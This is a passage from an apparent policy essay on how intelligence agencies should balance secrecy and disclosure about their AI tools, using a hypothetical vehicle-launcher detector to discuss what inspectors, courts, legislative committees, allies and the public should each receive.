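An adversary that learned that the launcher detector misses three times as many launchers in snow as on bare ground could move its launchers to snowy sites. It could also exploit the score threshold or the detector's reliance on the length of shadows if it knew about them. Agencies have good reason to keep such facts from the public and to limit how many people in government see them.

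Sometimes even the existence of a capability is a legitimate secret. If a hostile service believes that nobody can intercept a radio network, an agency can't reveal that it uses AI to identify speakers on that network. When someone requests records about such a capability, the agency can refuse to confirm or deny that any exist.

That reasoning doesn't apply to whole categories of use. Officials have already said publicly that agencies use AI to detect objects, translate calls, summarise text and draft reports. An adversary learns almost nothing from an official list of these categories, because it has to assume that all of them are in use. Agencies might object that an adversary can combine many harmless facts into a harmful one. That is a fair reason to check a list before publication, but it doesn't justify refusing to write one.

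Secrecy can also protect an agency from embarrassment. Deeks argues that it helps officials conceal mistakes, and gives the example of the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. Congress then gave President Johnson very broad authority to use force. One way to test a claim of secrecy is to ask what an adversary would do differently with the information. In the case of the snow results, an adversary that learned an agency had used a detector without testing it in winter could exploit the gap, so the agency can keep the detector's name secret until somebody has tested it. The agency has a much weaker case for hiding how many of its tools lack a required test.

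### Who should see what

A scheme of disclosure could give each audience as much as it needs for its own decisions:

| Audience | What it would receive | For the launcher detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and review bodies | the whole evidence file and the tool itself | weights, threshold, stored images, logs |
| Courts and tribunals | records of the disputed case and error rates for similar cases | not needed unless somebody brings a case |
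| Legislative committees | a regular summary, with the file on request | error rate for each setting, missing winter test, waivers, named official |
| Allied services | what they need to judge a shared report | how often its flags are right in similar searches |
| The public | categories of use, rules, totals for tests, waivers and serious errors | "software detects military vehicles in imagery" |

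Inspectors need the tool as well as the file because the file can be wrong. If they have only documents, they depend on tests that the agency designed. Agencies may object that every extra copy of a detector's weights gives spies another chance to steal them. Inspectors could avoid making copies by running their tests on the agency's own network. Checking 300 outputs from each of 300 tools would mean 90,000 cases, which is too many, so inspectors would have to choose some tools at random and add those with the most serious consequences.

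A court decides about one person, so it needs the records of that person's case. Deeks expects the FISC to ask for training data and error rates when the government applies to monitor an individual with the help of AI. Patel isn't sure it would and suggests that Congress require the government to disclose them. But the FISC normally hears only the government. In the watchlist case, the man's lawyer might not have the clearance to see the records. A court could appoint one who has it, but that lawyer probably couldn't discuss the secret parts with the man.

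Committees can cut an agency's budget or change the law, which inspectors can't do. That is a good reason to give committees error rates rather than descriptions of tests. But members have little time, and classified reports are easy to ignore. Patel also reports Deeks's concern that members of both parties may have little interest in oversight because they see AI as essential to competition with China. A summary that lists the worst results first would at least make those results harder to overlook.

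Sharing a detector's error rates with allies protects them from acting on a weak detection and gives them a reason to share their own test results. But it also reveals the detector's weaknesses to governments that could leak them. An agency could limit this risk by giving an ally only the error rate for the terrain in the scene being assessed.

The arguments over public disclosure are more evenly balanced. Without disclosure, citizens can't object to a category of use they would consider unacceptable, and Deeks describes two cases in which public pressure changed an agency's plans. But Patel warns that general statements can easily become boilerplate. The public might also misunderstand a figure such as 27%, which sounds alarming even though the detector may still be useful for finding leads.

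Totals would be more informative than general statements and would reveal little to an adversary. An agency could report that it used 40 detection tools, that 9 of them had not been tested for the setting in which analysts used them, and that it had corrected 6 reports because of AI errors. An adversary wouldn't know which 9 tools those were. Readers couldn't verify these numbers, so an inspector who had seen the classified files should confirm them before publication and say publicly if the agency refused to correct an error in them.
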